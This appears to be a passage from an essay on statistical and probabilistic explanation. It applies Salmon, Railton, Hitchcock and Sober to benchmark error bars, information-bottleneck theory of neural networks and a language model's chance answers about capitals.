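The figure is 40% for networks in general and 1% for networks released in this way. Milder forms of selection have a similar effect. A team that saw the prediction error rise sharply, as it did in two of the PolyPythias runs, might well go back to an earlier copy of the network or start again, so networks from such runs would rarely reach the public.

Survey researchers face the same problem when people decide whether to reply. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, explain how to correct for it in a simple case. A researcher writes to 500 men and 500 women, and 100 men and 50 women reply. The men average 7 on some measure and the women average 4, so the average of all the replies is 6. But each man who replied represents 5 of the men contacted, and each woman represents 10 of the women, so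 the correctly weighted average is 5.5. The correction works only if the researcher knows everything that affected who replied. For a released network, one would need to know how many runs the company abandoned and why. Outsiders who don't know this cannot treat the network as a typical product of its training procedure, or work out how atypical it is.

None of this affects the 15%, which depends on the weights of the released network and not on how the company chose it.

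### Error bars on test scores

Companies usually report a model's score on a set of test questions, or benchmark, as a single number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This is Fisher's hypothetical population applied to exams. The score on the benchmark then becomes an estimate of the model's underlying skill, and it should come with a standard error. For $n$ independent questions that are each right or wrong, and an average score of $\bar{s}$, the standard error is

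$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

A score of 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 94%.

Miller also separates two sources of luck. He writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score if it answered that question over and over, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one answer. For the question about Australia, $x_i$ is 0.80. A run that prints "Canberra" has an $\epsilon_i$ of 0.20, and the run that printed "Sydney" had one of −0.80. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the average score $\hat{\mu}$ divides in the same way:

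$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of test questions. The second comes from the decoder, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$. Asking each question several times reduces only the second term. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

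Miller advises against removing the decoder's randomness by setting the temperature to zero. At temperature zero, the program would always get Australia right, so $x_i$ would rise from 0.80 to 1, and the test would be measuring a different system. The scores on individual questions also move towards 0 or 1, which can increase the first term, and in one of his examples that term triples.

Miller's formula has to change when the questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on one set of results from models made by Anthropic, the AI company where he works. The probation officer has the same problem, but the researcher can see the groups.

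Some later work measures these kinds of variation separately. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) had four models answer every question on four benchmarks 50 times, and found that scores based on one random answer per question were unstable. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state which kind of variability their error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the choice of test data. This requirement is sensible because Miller's error bars are for one finished model and leave out the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points, but repeating the training with other seeds moved the score by about twice as much. An error bar from the questions alone would be enough for someone deciding whether to use that model, but far too narrow for someone comparing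 two ways of training.

The main objection to Miller's proposal is that nobody drew the questions at random. People wrote them, or collected them from exams and websites, and then dropped some. Hirschauer and colleagues hold that standard errors are meaningless for such convenience samples unless the researcher can correct for the selection. They add that if the data already cover the whole population, there is nothing left to infer. If the quiz on capitals includes every country, for example, no unseen capitals remain, and the interval from 86% to 94% doesn't estimate anything, except perhaps a score on hypothetical countries. The decoder's random sampling would still make the score vary each time the quiz is run, but the second term of Miller's formula is enough to account for that.

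Miller calls the super-population hypothetical and does not argue that benchmarks come from one. His formulas apply literally when a researcher draws 500 questions at random from a benchmark of 5,000 to estimate the score on all of them. In other cases, the error bar shows how uncertain the score would be if the questions were a random sample. This can still be useful as a warning, because a score difference that random sampling could easily produce is weak evidence that one model has more skill than another.

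A narrow error bar is less informative than it seems, because it doesn't account for bias in how people chose the questions. For the network that reads mammograms, Miller's formula gives a 95% interval less than two points wide, yet agreement with experts was 13 points higher in later use at the hospital. Either the images were different or the experts judged them differently, and no calculation from the test images alone could have revealed the change.

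## Explaining by the factors that change a probability

Salmon turned the search for the right reference class into a theory of explanation. On his view, we explain an outcome by dividing the reference class according to every factor that changes the outcome's probability, then saying which part the case falls into.

### Salmon's model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the model. Within a class $A$, a factor $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ if it changes the probability of $B$:

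$$P(B \mid A.C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

A homogeneous partition divides $A$ into cells so that every case falls into exactly one cell. Each cell has a different probability of $B$, and no further factor divides any cell into parts with different probabilities. To explain why a member of $A$ has $B$, one gives the probability of $B$ in $A$, the partition, the probability of $B$ in each cell, and the cell that contains the member.

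Suppose researchers ask a program 1,000 questions about capitals, five for each of 200 countries, and it gets 10% of them wrong. The error rate is 30% on the 200 questions where the capital is not the country's largest city, and 5% on the other 800. Typing a question in uppercase changes neither rate, so that factor does not divide the questions further. But how often the training text mentions a country does divide the group of 200. The error rate is 50% on the 100 questions about rarely mentioned countries and 10% on the other 100. The group of 200 was therefore not homogeneous, and its 30% error rate was an average of two different rates. If rarity makes no difference among the other 800 questions, and no other factor changes the error rate, the partition has three cells: the group of 800 and the two groups of 100.

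| Cell | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital is the largest city | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Capital is not the largest city, country often mentioned | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Capital is not the largest city, country seldom mentioned | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, but its largest town is Koror. If the program answers "Koror", Salmon's explanation consists of the overall rate of 10%, the table, and the fact that Palau belongs in the last row.

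The model excludes irrelevant facts, which Hempel's conditions allow. In one of Salmon's examples, a man takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. The probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without the pills, so the model excludes the pills from the explanation. They are relevant among women because they change the probability there. The model also excludes hexing from an explanation of why salt dissolved, because hexed and ordinary salt are equally likely to dissolve.

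### Low probabilities, opposite outcomes and causes

Salmon rejected Hempel's requirement that an explanation make the event highly probable. His model can therefore explain a wrong answer about the capital of France by placing the question in the cell with a 5% error rate, even though errors there are rarer than average.

Salmon also accepted that the same information can explain opposite outcomes. If the program answers "Ngerulmud" the next time someone asks about Palau, the overall rate, the table and the row will be the same as before. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, a discussion of Salmon's 1984 book, takes this as a reason to stop looking for statistical explanations of single outcomes. He asks whether scientists need them for anything, such as comparing theories. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom stipulated that electrons have only certain energies, whereas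 modern quantum mechanics derives this from a general equation. Physicists can prefer the modern theory for that reason without asking why a particular atom decayed. Salmon's defenders would have to find a comparison of real theories that depends on explaining single outcomes.

A more damaging objection is that statistical relevance does not reveal causes. Salmon thought it could at least show that a falling barometer does not explain the storm that follows. Once we know the air pressure, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm, while the pressure still matters once we know the reading. But the same relations would hold if the barometer's fall lowered the pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm.

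The capitals example has the same problem. Suppose the model makes more errors about countries with short encyclopedia articles, but article length makes no difference once we know how often the training text mentions the country. Perhaps people write little about some countries, which leads to both short articles and few mentions. Or perhaps short articles lead other writers to mention a country less. Both explanations fit the same probabilities, but lengthening the articles would reduce errors only if the second is true.

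By 1984 Salmon no longer thought that statistical relevance relations explain anything by themselves. As Woodward describes the new position, researchers first collect these relations as evidence, then explain them by tracing the causal processes that produce them.

### Objective and epistemic homogeneity

A class is epistemically homogeneous if nobody knows of a factor that would divide it further, and objectively homogeneous if no such factor exists. The 200 questions with a 30% error rate were epistemically homogeneous until someone thought of checking how often the training text mentions each country, but they were never objectively homogeneous, because that factor already divided them.

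Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity depends on what scientists know, so he could not call a statistical explanation true. Salmon required objective homogeneity instead, which avoids that problem but is very hard to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum mechanics plausibly achieves it. The theory gives a probability that a particle will pass through a barrier, and on the usual understanding no hidden factor would change that probability. Recovery from a streptococcus infection is different because it also depends on the patient's immune system, general health and the exact strain. Juvenile delinquency, one of Salmon's longer examples, is different too, because researchers often model it with equations that would determine each boy's behaviour if they included every variable. If statistical explanation requires objective homogeneity, there may be no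 examples outside quantum mechanics.

The capitals table does not meet the standard either, because when the decoder uses an ordinary random-number generator, its draw divides every cell further. The question of whether a statistical explanation needs objective homogeneity arises for deterministic systems in general.

### From partitions to sufficient statistics

Räz (2022) argues in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* that Salmon's model can nevertheless help us understand neural networks. He first proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, which statisticians use to summarise data without losing the information they need.

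A statistic is anything computed from data. It is sufficient for an unknown $Y$ if, once we know the statistic, the rest of the data gives no further information about $Y$. For example, the number of heads in 1,000 tosses is sufficient for a coin's bias, because the order of the heads and tails gives no further information about the bias. A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it discards as much of the data as possible while remaining sufficient.

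In the capitals example, the data is the full question and $Y$ is whether the answer is wrong. The full question is sufficient but not minimal, because it includes irrelevant details such as capital letters. Knowing only whether the capital is the largest city is not sufficient, because it leaves out how often the training text mentions the country. The row of the table is sufficient and minimal. Salmon's condition that no factor divides a cell further makes the partition sufficient, and his condition that every cell has a different probability makes it minimal.

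Minimal sufficient statistics are much shorter than the data chiefly for the exponential family of distributions, which includes the normal distribution and the distribution of coin tosses. For many other distributions, the shortest sufficient summary is nearly as long as the data. The same is probably true of photographs. If $Y$ is whether a photograph shows a cat, almost every blurred or partly hidden animal has a slightly different probability of being one. A homogeneous partition would then have almost as many cells as there are photographs.

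### The information bottleneck

Räz therefore turns to the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. It looks for a summary $T$ of the input $X$ that is short but still says a lot about $Y$. It does so by making the following quantity as small as possible:

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The letter $I$ stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it as

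$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. So $I(X;T)$ measures how much the summary retains about the input, and $I(T;Y)$ measures how much it reveals about the thing to be predicted. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for each bit about $Y$.

The capitals example shows how the trade-off works. Treat the 1,000 questions as equally likely, and compare four ways of grouping them.

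| Grouping $T$ | $I(X;T)$, in bits | $I(T;Y)$, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 0 | 0 |
| The 50% cell, and everything else | 0.469 | 0.0904 |
| The three cells | 0.922 | 0.0930 |
| Every question separately | 9.97 | 0.0930 |

The three cells carry as much information about errors as the full list of questions, but take less than a tenth as much information to specify. Merging the 5% and 10% cells cuts that amount by about half and loses less than 3% of the information about errors. The merged grouping gives the lowest value for any $\beta$ between about 5 and 176, above which the three-cell partition does.

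The bottleneck generalises minimal sufficient statistics by allowing a summary to leave out some relevant information if keeping it would make the summary too complex. But the merged group of 900 questions is not homogeneous, since it combines error rates of 5% and 10%. Salmon considered an explanation defective if it left out a relevant factor, whereas the bottleneck permits this if the factor matters little enough. The threshold depends on $\beta$, which someone has to choose.

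The last step is to apply the method to networks. Each layer transforms the input, so one can treat its output as $T$. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task whose inputs were the 4,096 binary strings of length 12. The inputs fall into 64 classes, and the probability of each label depends only on the class. These classes are a minimal sufficient partition for rules of this kind, so a network could in principle ignore all differences between inputs in the same class.

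They repeated the training from 50 random starting points and estimated both quantities for every layer throughout. The layers first gained information about the labels, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, and believed it was largely responsible for networks' success on new cases. If they were right, training would lead a network towards something like Salmon's partition, and $\beta$ would determine how closely the network approached it.

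### Whether networks compress

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) and got the same result. Then they changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its total input. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. With ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the information about the input rose throughout training and the compression disappeared.

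They traced the difference to how information was measured. A network that computes a fixed function of continuous inputs usually has infinite mutual information between its input and a hidden layer, because the layer's exact output gives unlimited detail about the input. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 bins of equal width. As training increases the weights, tanh pushes more outputs close to −1 or 1, so most of them end up in the two outermost bins and the measured information drops. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading out.

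The network computes with the exact numbers, not the binned ones. Saxe and colleagues also describe networks that compute the same function, and so do equally well on new cases, but have different mutual information once the researcher adds the noise needed to make it finite. The measured compression therefore cannot by itself explain how well a network does on new cases.

Their other experiments support the same conclusion. Some networks did well on new cases without compressing, and a tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed but did noticeably worse on new cases than on its training data. Compression also appeared when every adjustment used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. They also found a mistake in the original reasoning. Random training might spread the weights widely across many training runs, but that spread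 doesn't determine $H(X \mid T)$, which measures uncertainty about the inputs to a single trained network.

Later work has not restored the general claim. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used bins that adapt to the network and found compression with other activation functions, though the amount varied greatly with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better results on new cases. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by using networks whose units have a limited set of possible outputs, so the information is finite and can be computed exactly. It found no compression in hidden layers with ReLU, and with tanh it found compression only in the last hidden layer.

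### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Recent research either changes the theory or tests it in new settings. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that, of five activation functions, the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. They propose a measure based on synergy, the information that features provide jointly but not separately. For instance, if $Z$ is 1 exactly when two random binary digits differ, neither digit alone provides any information about $Z$, but together they determine it. The new measure shows compression with all five functions, but it measures a different quantity from the one networks compress according to the original theory, so this result does not vindicate that theory.

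Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose units have discrete outputs and considered only cases where the estimates are reliable. Compression was frequent late in training, but it did not consistently go with better results on new cases, and the relation depended on the task, network design and training method. Compression can therefore be real without generally explaining why networks do well on new cases.

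The most favourable evidence comes from large language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed models of three sizes through training. Those with 7 billion and 32 billion weights and biases showed the two phases, but the one with 1 billion never compressed much. The paper also compared 47 finished models by the ratio $I(T;Y)/I(X;T)$, where a higher ratio means less wasted information. The ratio correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

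This result deserves weight because it concerns models that people actually use and the researchers measured information on ordinary web text instead of the test questions. But a correlation between finished models cannot show that compression caused the better performance. The estimates also depend on how the researchers divide up the layers' outputs, and they cover only a few neighbouring words of context. Conklin and colleagues say that their figures are useful for comparing models but are not the true amounts of information.

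Some apparent compression may come mostly from a network's design rather than from learning. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. Later layers generally lost more, but the loss depended mainly on how narrow a layer was relative to its input. Trained layers did not consistently retain more or less than layers with random weights.

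There is also a theoretical reason why a short summary is not enough. A network could memorise which training photographs show cats and record only "cat" or "no cat" in its last hidden layer. That layer would retain at most one bit about each photograph and predict the training labels perfectly, yet the network might fail on every new photograph. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain that the original criterion misses this because it treats the rule for producing the summary as fixed in advance, when the network learns that rule from the training data. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected the theory by adding a term for how much the rule depends on the training data, and used it to prove the first rigorous limit, based on the bottleneck, on how much worse a network is likely to do on new cases than on its training data.

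Yang and colleagues show that the length of a description of the weights puts an upper limit on the added term. They estimate that length from the training run by comparing how well the partly trained networks predicted upcoming labels with how well the finished network fits them. On two standard image datasets, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new cases. This approach requires the weights to be compressible, which differs from Salmon's requirement because his partitions divide the inputs.

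### Relations between variables

Räz's proof about partitions and sufficient statistics does not depend on these experiments. The experiments do undermine the claim that ordinary training generally leads networks to approximate such a partition, and that this is why the networks succeed.

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that learning a task can involve discarding information that is statistically irrelevant to it, even without a separate phase of compression. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on data in which 30 inputs mattered to the answer and 70 were noise. The network's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30.

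Räz calls the kind of explanation he proposes general, mathematical and subcausal. It relates whole variables, such as the inputs, a layer's outputs and the labels, and it can show why a summary that omits certain differences between inputs predicts the labels as well as the inputs do. It does not identify causes. Mutual information is symmetric ($I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$), so it would be the same whichever variable influenced the other. It also stays the same under any reversible recoding of a layer, so networks with different internal workings can have identical values.

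Mutual information also does not explain single outputs, because it is an average. In the capitals example, the 0.0930 bits is an average over all 1,000 questions, so it does not explain the one answer about Palau.

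## Whether a chance process has to be explained by probabilities

Single outcomes are hardest to explain when they happen by chance. Railton describes a simple case in *Probability, Explanation, Information* (1981). Two radioactive nuclei are in the same physical state and the same surroundings, yet over a certain period one decays and the other does not. On the dominant interpretation of quantum mechanics, no hidden difference between them accounts for this. It may then seem that only probabilities can explain why the first nucleus decayed:

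1. The complete state of the system beforehand, together with the laws, leaves several outcomes open.
2. To explain an outcome is to show what produced it or why it was to be expected.
3. When no universal law settles the outcome, only a probabilistic law can show either of these things.
4. An explanation of the outcome therefore has to be probabilistic.

Railton accepts the conclusion, though he thinks an explanation need not show that the outcome was to be expected. Gijsbers thinks that probabilistic laws cannot explain chance outcomes either, and concludes that these outcomes have no explanation. Other philosophers hold that an explanation can often just name a cause, without citing any law.

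### Railton's model

Railton's main example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so a particular nucleus has about a 1 in 57 trillion probability of decaying in a given hour.

The explanation starts with the physics of the nucleus. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around it is 24.2 million electronvolts high, so under classical physics the particle cannot escape. Under quantum mechanics, it has a small probability of turning up outside the barrier, an effect called tunnelling. Physicists can derive the decay constant $\lambda$ from the equations for a nucleus of uranium's size, with some simplifying assumptions about its interior. This constant fixes the probability of decay in a period of any length $\theta$. The rest of the explanation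 has four parts.

- The law: every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda\theta}$ of emitting an alpha particle in any period of length $\theta$, unless outside radiation reaches it.
- The fact: this was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation reached it before or during the period.
- The deduced chance: this nucleus had a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda\theta}$ of emitting an alpha particle in that period.
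- The added note: it did emit one.

Railton calls this the deductive-nomological-probabilistic model. Unlike Hempel's inductive explanations, it does not conclude that the event occurred. Its conclusion is about the event's chance, so Railton can deduce it. In general form, with $F$ for the kind of system, $G$ for the outcome and $e$ for the particular system:

$$\begin{array}{l} \text{At any time, anything that is } F \text{ has probability } p \text{ of becoming } G \\ e \text{ is } F \text{ at time } t_0 \\ \hline e \text{ has probability } p \text{ of becoming } G \text{ at } t_0 \\ (e \text{ did become } G) \end{array}$$

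The note in brackets is not a premise. Salmon points out in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the subject, that adding it to the premises would make the explanation circular. But without the note, the argument explains only why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying. The note also helps us explain later events. For example, to explain a mark on a photographic plate near the uranium, we need to know that the nucleus decayed, not just its chance of decaying.

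Railton says that his explanation shows how a small physical possibility of decay arose, and includes the fact that the decay then happened. It does not show why the decay had to happen or why anyone could have expected it, because neither was true. He says that people are asking for "chances without chance" when they want a reason why the decay happened this time.

The model therefore does not require a high probability. Like Jeffrey, Railton thinks that improbable outcomes can be explained as well as probable ones. He adds that Hempel's demand for a high probability has an odd result for a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. A halt on red has a probability of 0.99 and could be explained, but a halt at any particular red stop has a probability of only 0.01 and could not, even though the wheel can only halt on red by halting at one of those stops.

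Railton's model also doesn't need Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, which restricted explanations to the narrowest relevant class that scientists knew of. Uranium-238 emits 23% of its alpha particles with an energy of 4.13 million electronvolts and 77% with 4.18 million. If physicists discovered that the two groups came from two types of nucleus with different decay constants, Hempel would say that the old explanation had been acceptable until the discovery and then became too unspecific. Railton would say that it had always been false, because its law gave every nucleus the same chance of decaying and none of them had that chance.

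According to nuclear theory, a nucleus about to emit a slower alpha particle is no different from one about to emit a faster one. The law is therefore true, even when someone measures the particle's energy. It explains why an alpha particle came out, but not why the particle had the energy it did.

### Propensities and intervening causes

The deduction works only if the law applies to each nucleus, because a law about only the share of nuclei that decay in a large sample would imply nothing about a single nucleus. Railton therefore interprets the probability as a propensity, the strength of a single system's physical tendency to produce a certain outcome.

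A propensity can differ from a frequency. Suppose a coin has a true chance of 0.5 of landing heads, but in a long series it lands heads on every even-numbered toss and tails on every odd-numbered one. Someone who equates probability with frequency might say that heads had a probability of 1 on the even-numbered tosses. For Railton, heads had a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and the strange pattern was one of many that chance could produce.

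Railton admits that propensities are notoriously unclear. Salmon thinks highly of the model but denies that propensities obey the rules of probability. One well-known difficulty is that those rules also give the probability of a cause given its effect. If we know how often faulty and sound machines jam, and how common faults are, we can calculate the probability that a jammed machine was faulty. But jamming has no tendency to cause an earlier fault.

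Cuffaro (2008), in *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, wants to keep the model without the propensities, because he thinks a theory of explanation should not take sides on metaphysical questions. But the model cannot be completely neutral, because the deduction needs a probability that belongs to the single nucleus, even if we don't call that probability a propensity. People who think all probabilities are frequencies therefore cannot use the model.

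Another objection is that an explanation might meet all of Railton's conditions and still be wrong, because something else caused the event. Critics of Hempel used cases like this against his model. A man swallows a dose of arsenic that always kills within a day, but an hour later a bus runs him over. We can deduce from the law about arsenic and the fact that he took it that he would be dead by the next day, but it was the bus that killed him. Gluck and Gimbel (1997), in *An Intervening Cause Counterexample to Railton's DNP Model of Explanation*, concede that the usual form of these cases does not work against Railton. They construct a new form that they believe does, and conclude that his conditions, like those of the earlier models, are not sufficient.

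A case with two atoms illustrates the difficulty. Someone puts an atom of uranium-238 and an atom of radium-226 in an otherwise empty box. Later the box contains an alpha particle, the radium atom and an atom of thorium-234, which is what uranium-238 turns into when it emits an alpha particle. To explain the alpha particle, we could deduce the chance that at least one of the atoms would emit one, and add that an alpha particle appeared. This would all be true, but nearly all of that chance came from the radium atom, which was far more likely to decay but did not. Railton could reply that we should have explained the decay of the uranium instead. That is the better explanation, but we can only choose it because we already know from the thorium which atom emitted the particle.

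### Whether chance outcomes have explanations at all

Gijsbers holds that to explain something is to show what determined it. One of his examples is an atom of neptunium-229, which has a half-life of four minutes and happens to decay after 6 minutes and 22 seconds. Nothing determined that it would decay then, so he thinks nobody can explain why it did, and anyone who says it happened "by chance" is admitting this. Nobody can even explain why it decayed within three million years, since it had a tiny chance of lasting longer. But quantum mechanics does explain why the atom had a 75% chance of decaying within eight minutes, and why it was possible for it to decay when it did.

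Railton agrees that no fact determined when the atom would decay, but he thinks that deducing the chance of the decay explains why it happened. He argues that once we know the mechanism, the chance and the outcome, there is nothing more to say about why the atom decayed. Woodward questions this step in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*. He imagines an event with no causes or laws that happens now and then, with a frequency that varies unpredictably. There is nothing more to say about why that event happens either, yet it seems a clear example of something we cannot explain. Uranium is different because its decay has a law and a mechanism. Railton therefore has to argue that these explain the decay, because having nothing more to add does not show that they do.

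Mellor argued against Jeffrey that whatever explains an event cannot also explain its absence, and this principle favours Gijsbers. If the uranium nucleus had not decayed, the law, fact and deduced chance in Railton's account would have been the same, and only the note, which just reports what happened, would have changed.

Salmon rejects the principle that the same facts cannot explain opposite outcomes, because he thinks keeping it would mean giving up on explaining chance outcomes. Defenders of the principle worry that abandoning it would let in empty explanations. For example, a family might explain a patient's recovery by God's will, and would have explained the patient's death the same way. Salmon replies that this explanation is empty because nobody has an independent way to find out what God wills. Physicists, however, can measure the decay constant of uranium on a large sample without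 knowing what any particular nucleus will do.

Salmon also objects that views like Gijsbers's leave too little explained. On such a view, quantum mechanics explains how crystals scatter electrons in general, but not the particular pattern that Davisson and Germer obtained in their scattering experiment. Courts also need explanations of particular events that may involve chance, such as the collapse of an oil tank or a smoker's lung cancer.

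Gijsbers replies that whether chance events exist is a separate question from whether they have explanations. We could infer that chance events have explanations only by assuming that everything does, an assumption Salmon would not want to defend. This reply is sound, but Gijsbers's standard for explanation is very strict. It implies that nobody can explain why about half of 100 trillion neptunium atoms decayed in four minutes, although a noticeably different result was practically impossible.

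The philosopher John Watkins also thought that all explanations are deductive, but he was more willing to accept explanations involving large numbers of atoms. Salmon reports that Watkins proposed treating a statistical law as universal in cases like Hempel's radon sample, so that we can deduce the result. In that example, the chance of a result outside the expected range is less than 1 in $10^{10^{15}}$.

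Gijsbers's standard may also rule out many ordinary explanations. In Railton's example of the light, opening the circuit would not strictly explain why the light went out, because atomic decay had a tiny chance of keeping it lit. Railton instead concludes from the same physics that virtually all explanations of particular facts are probabilistic. He admits this is counterintuitive. For instance, a popular revolution would succeed partly because, by luck, the earth's unstable nuclei did not all split in rapid succession.

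### Naming a cause

In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, Jones has paresis, a disease of the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and most people with untreated syphilis never get it. "Jones got paresis because he had untreated syphilis" seems to be a good explanation, even though the syphilis did not make paresis likely and the explanation includes no probability.

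The example does not settle the matter, because unknown factors may determine which patients get paresis. Woodward's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include a case that clearly involves chance. Someone puts a radioactive source in a chamber with a cat for a fixed time. If the source decays during that time, a Geiger counter triggers the release of a poisonous gas. The source does decay, and the cat dies. According to Woodward, introducing the source explains the death if three conditions hold:

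- the source was introduced and the cat died;
- if the source had not been introduced, the cat would not have died;
- on at least some other occasions, introducing the source would give the cat's death a probability above zero.

He offers this as a rough proposal for cases without a backup cause, such as a second poison that would have killed the cat anyway. The size of the probability does not matter. The proposal is consistent with the principle that Salmon gave up. If the cat had survived, the source would not explain its survival, because the cat would also have survived without the source.

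*Indeterministic Explanation* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, similarly argues that the principle rules out explanations of chance events only if we assume that all explanations are deductive. The dissertation nevertheless defends the deductive view.

Salmon argues against the deductive view with two imaginary vending machines, which he takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The first never gives a chocolate bar without a coin, but sometimes fails by chance when it gets one. The second always gives a bar for a coin, but sometimes gives one by chance without a coin. If a customer puts a coin in each machine and gets a bar from each, the coin caused the first machine's bar to come out, since none would have come out without it. Mackie thinks we cannot say this of the second machine, because a bar might have come out anyway. But only with the second machine can we deduce from the coin that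 a bar would come out. On the deductive view, then, the coin explains the bar only where it may not have been the cause. Salmon thinks this is the wrong way round, and he seems to be right.

If naming a cause is enough, premise 3 is false, because we can show what produced an outcome without citing a law. Railton can reply with a distinction, which Salmon explains, between the ideal explanatory text, a complete account of an event with all its laws and mechanisms, and the explanatory information that people actually give. "The source killed the cat" supplies some of this information, even if the complete account would include a law about decay. This is a reasonable way to describe the cat case, but it weakens the argument's conclusion. The complete account may have to include a probabilistic law, but nobody has to state that law or even know it.

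Naming a cause can also leave out what people want to know. The user's question about Australia was a cause of the answer "Sydney", because without the question the program would have printed nothing. But the same question usually produces "Canberra", and the user wants to know why it did not this time.

### Why this outcome and not another

A contrastive question has the form "why this rather than that?" Sober (2020), in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, discusses the familiar example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, in which each contrast needs a different explanation. Perhaps Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops because banks had more money, and banks rather than bars because bar owners were ready to use weapons.

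Railton and the philosopher David Lewis thought that we can explain chance events, but can never explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise and argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also answer such contrastive questions about them.

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an answer to why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a cause on one side of the contrast and the absence of a corresponding event on the other. For example, Jones rather than Smith got paresis because only Jones had syphilis. Sober objects that this does not fit every case. A coin's heavy bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, even though the bias is a cause both of its landing heads and of its not landing tails.

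Hitchcock asks instead whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome once we assume that one of the two alternatives occurred. In symbols, $X$ is relevant to why $E$ happened rather than $A$ if

$$P(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } A)) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } A).$$

Suppose the user's question about Australia mentioned the opera house, as half of such questions do. The program gives Canberra a probability of 0.80 and Sydney 0.15 when the question mentions the opera house, and 0.90 and 0.05 when it doesn't. Given that the answer was one of these two cities, the probability of Sydney is $0.15/0.95 \approx 0.16$ for questions that mention the opera house and $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.11$ for all questions. The mention of the opera house is therefore relevant by Hitchcock's condition.

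Sober denies that relevance is enough. The condition is symmetric, since anything that changes Sydney's share of the 0.95 also changes Canberra's. The opera house would therefore be just as relevant to why the program printed "Canberra" rather than "Sydney" on another run. Sober thinks an explanation has to cite something that favours what happened over the alternative, and even with the opera house in the question, Canberra was more than five times as probable as Sydney. He also sees no general reason to assume that one of the two alternatives occurred, since the program could have printed "Melbourne".

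On Sober's own condition, $X$ explains why $E$ happened rather than $A$ if $X$ is true, $E$ happened and $A$ did not, $X$ adequately describes what caused both of these facts, and

$$P_X(E) > P_X(A),$$

where $P_X$ is the probability that $X$ gives to each outcome. He applies this to paresis. Syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith got the disease, but not why Jones got it rather than escaping it, because even with syphilis he was more likely to escape. If he had escaped, the syphilis would not explain that either, since it made escape less likely than it would otherwise have been.

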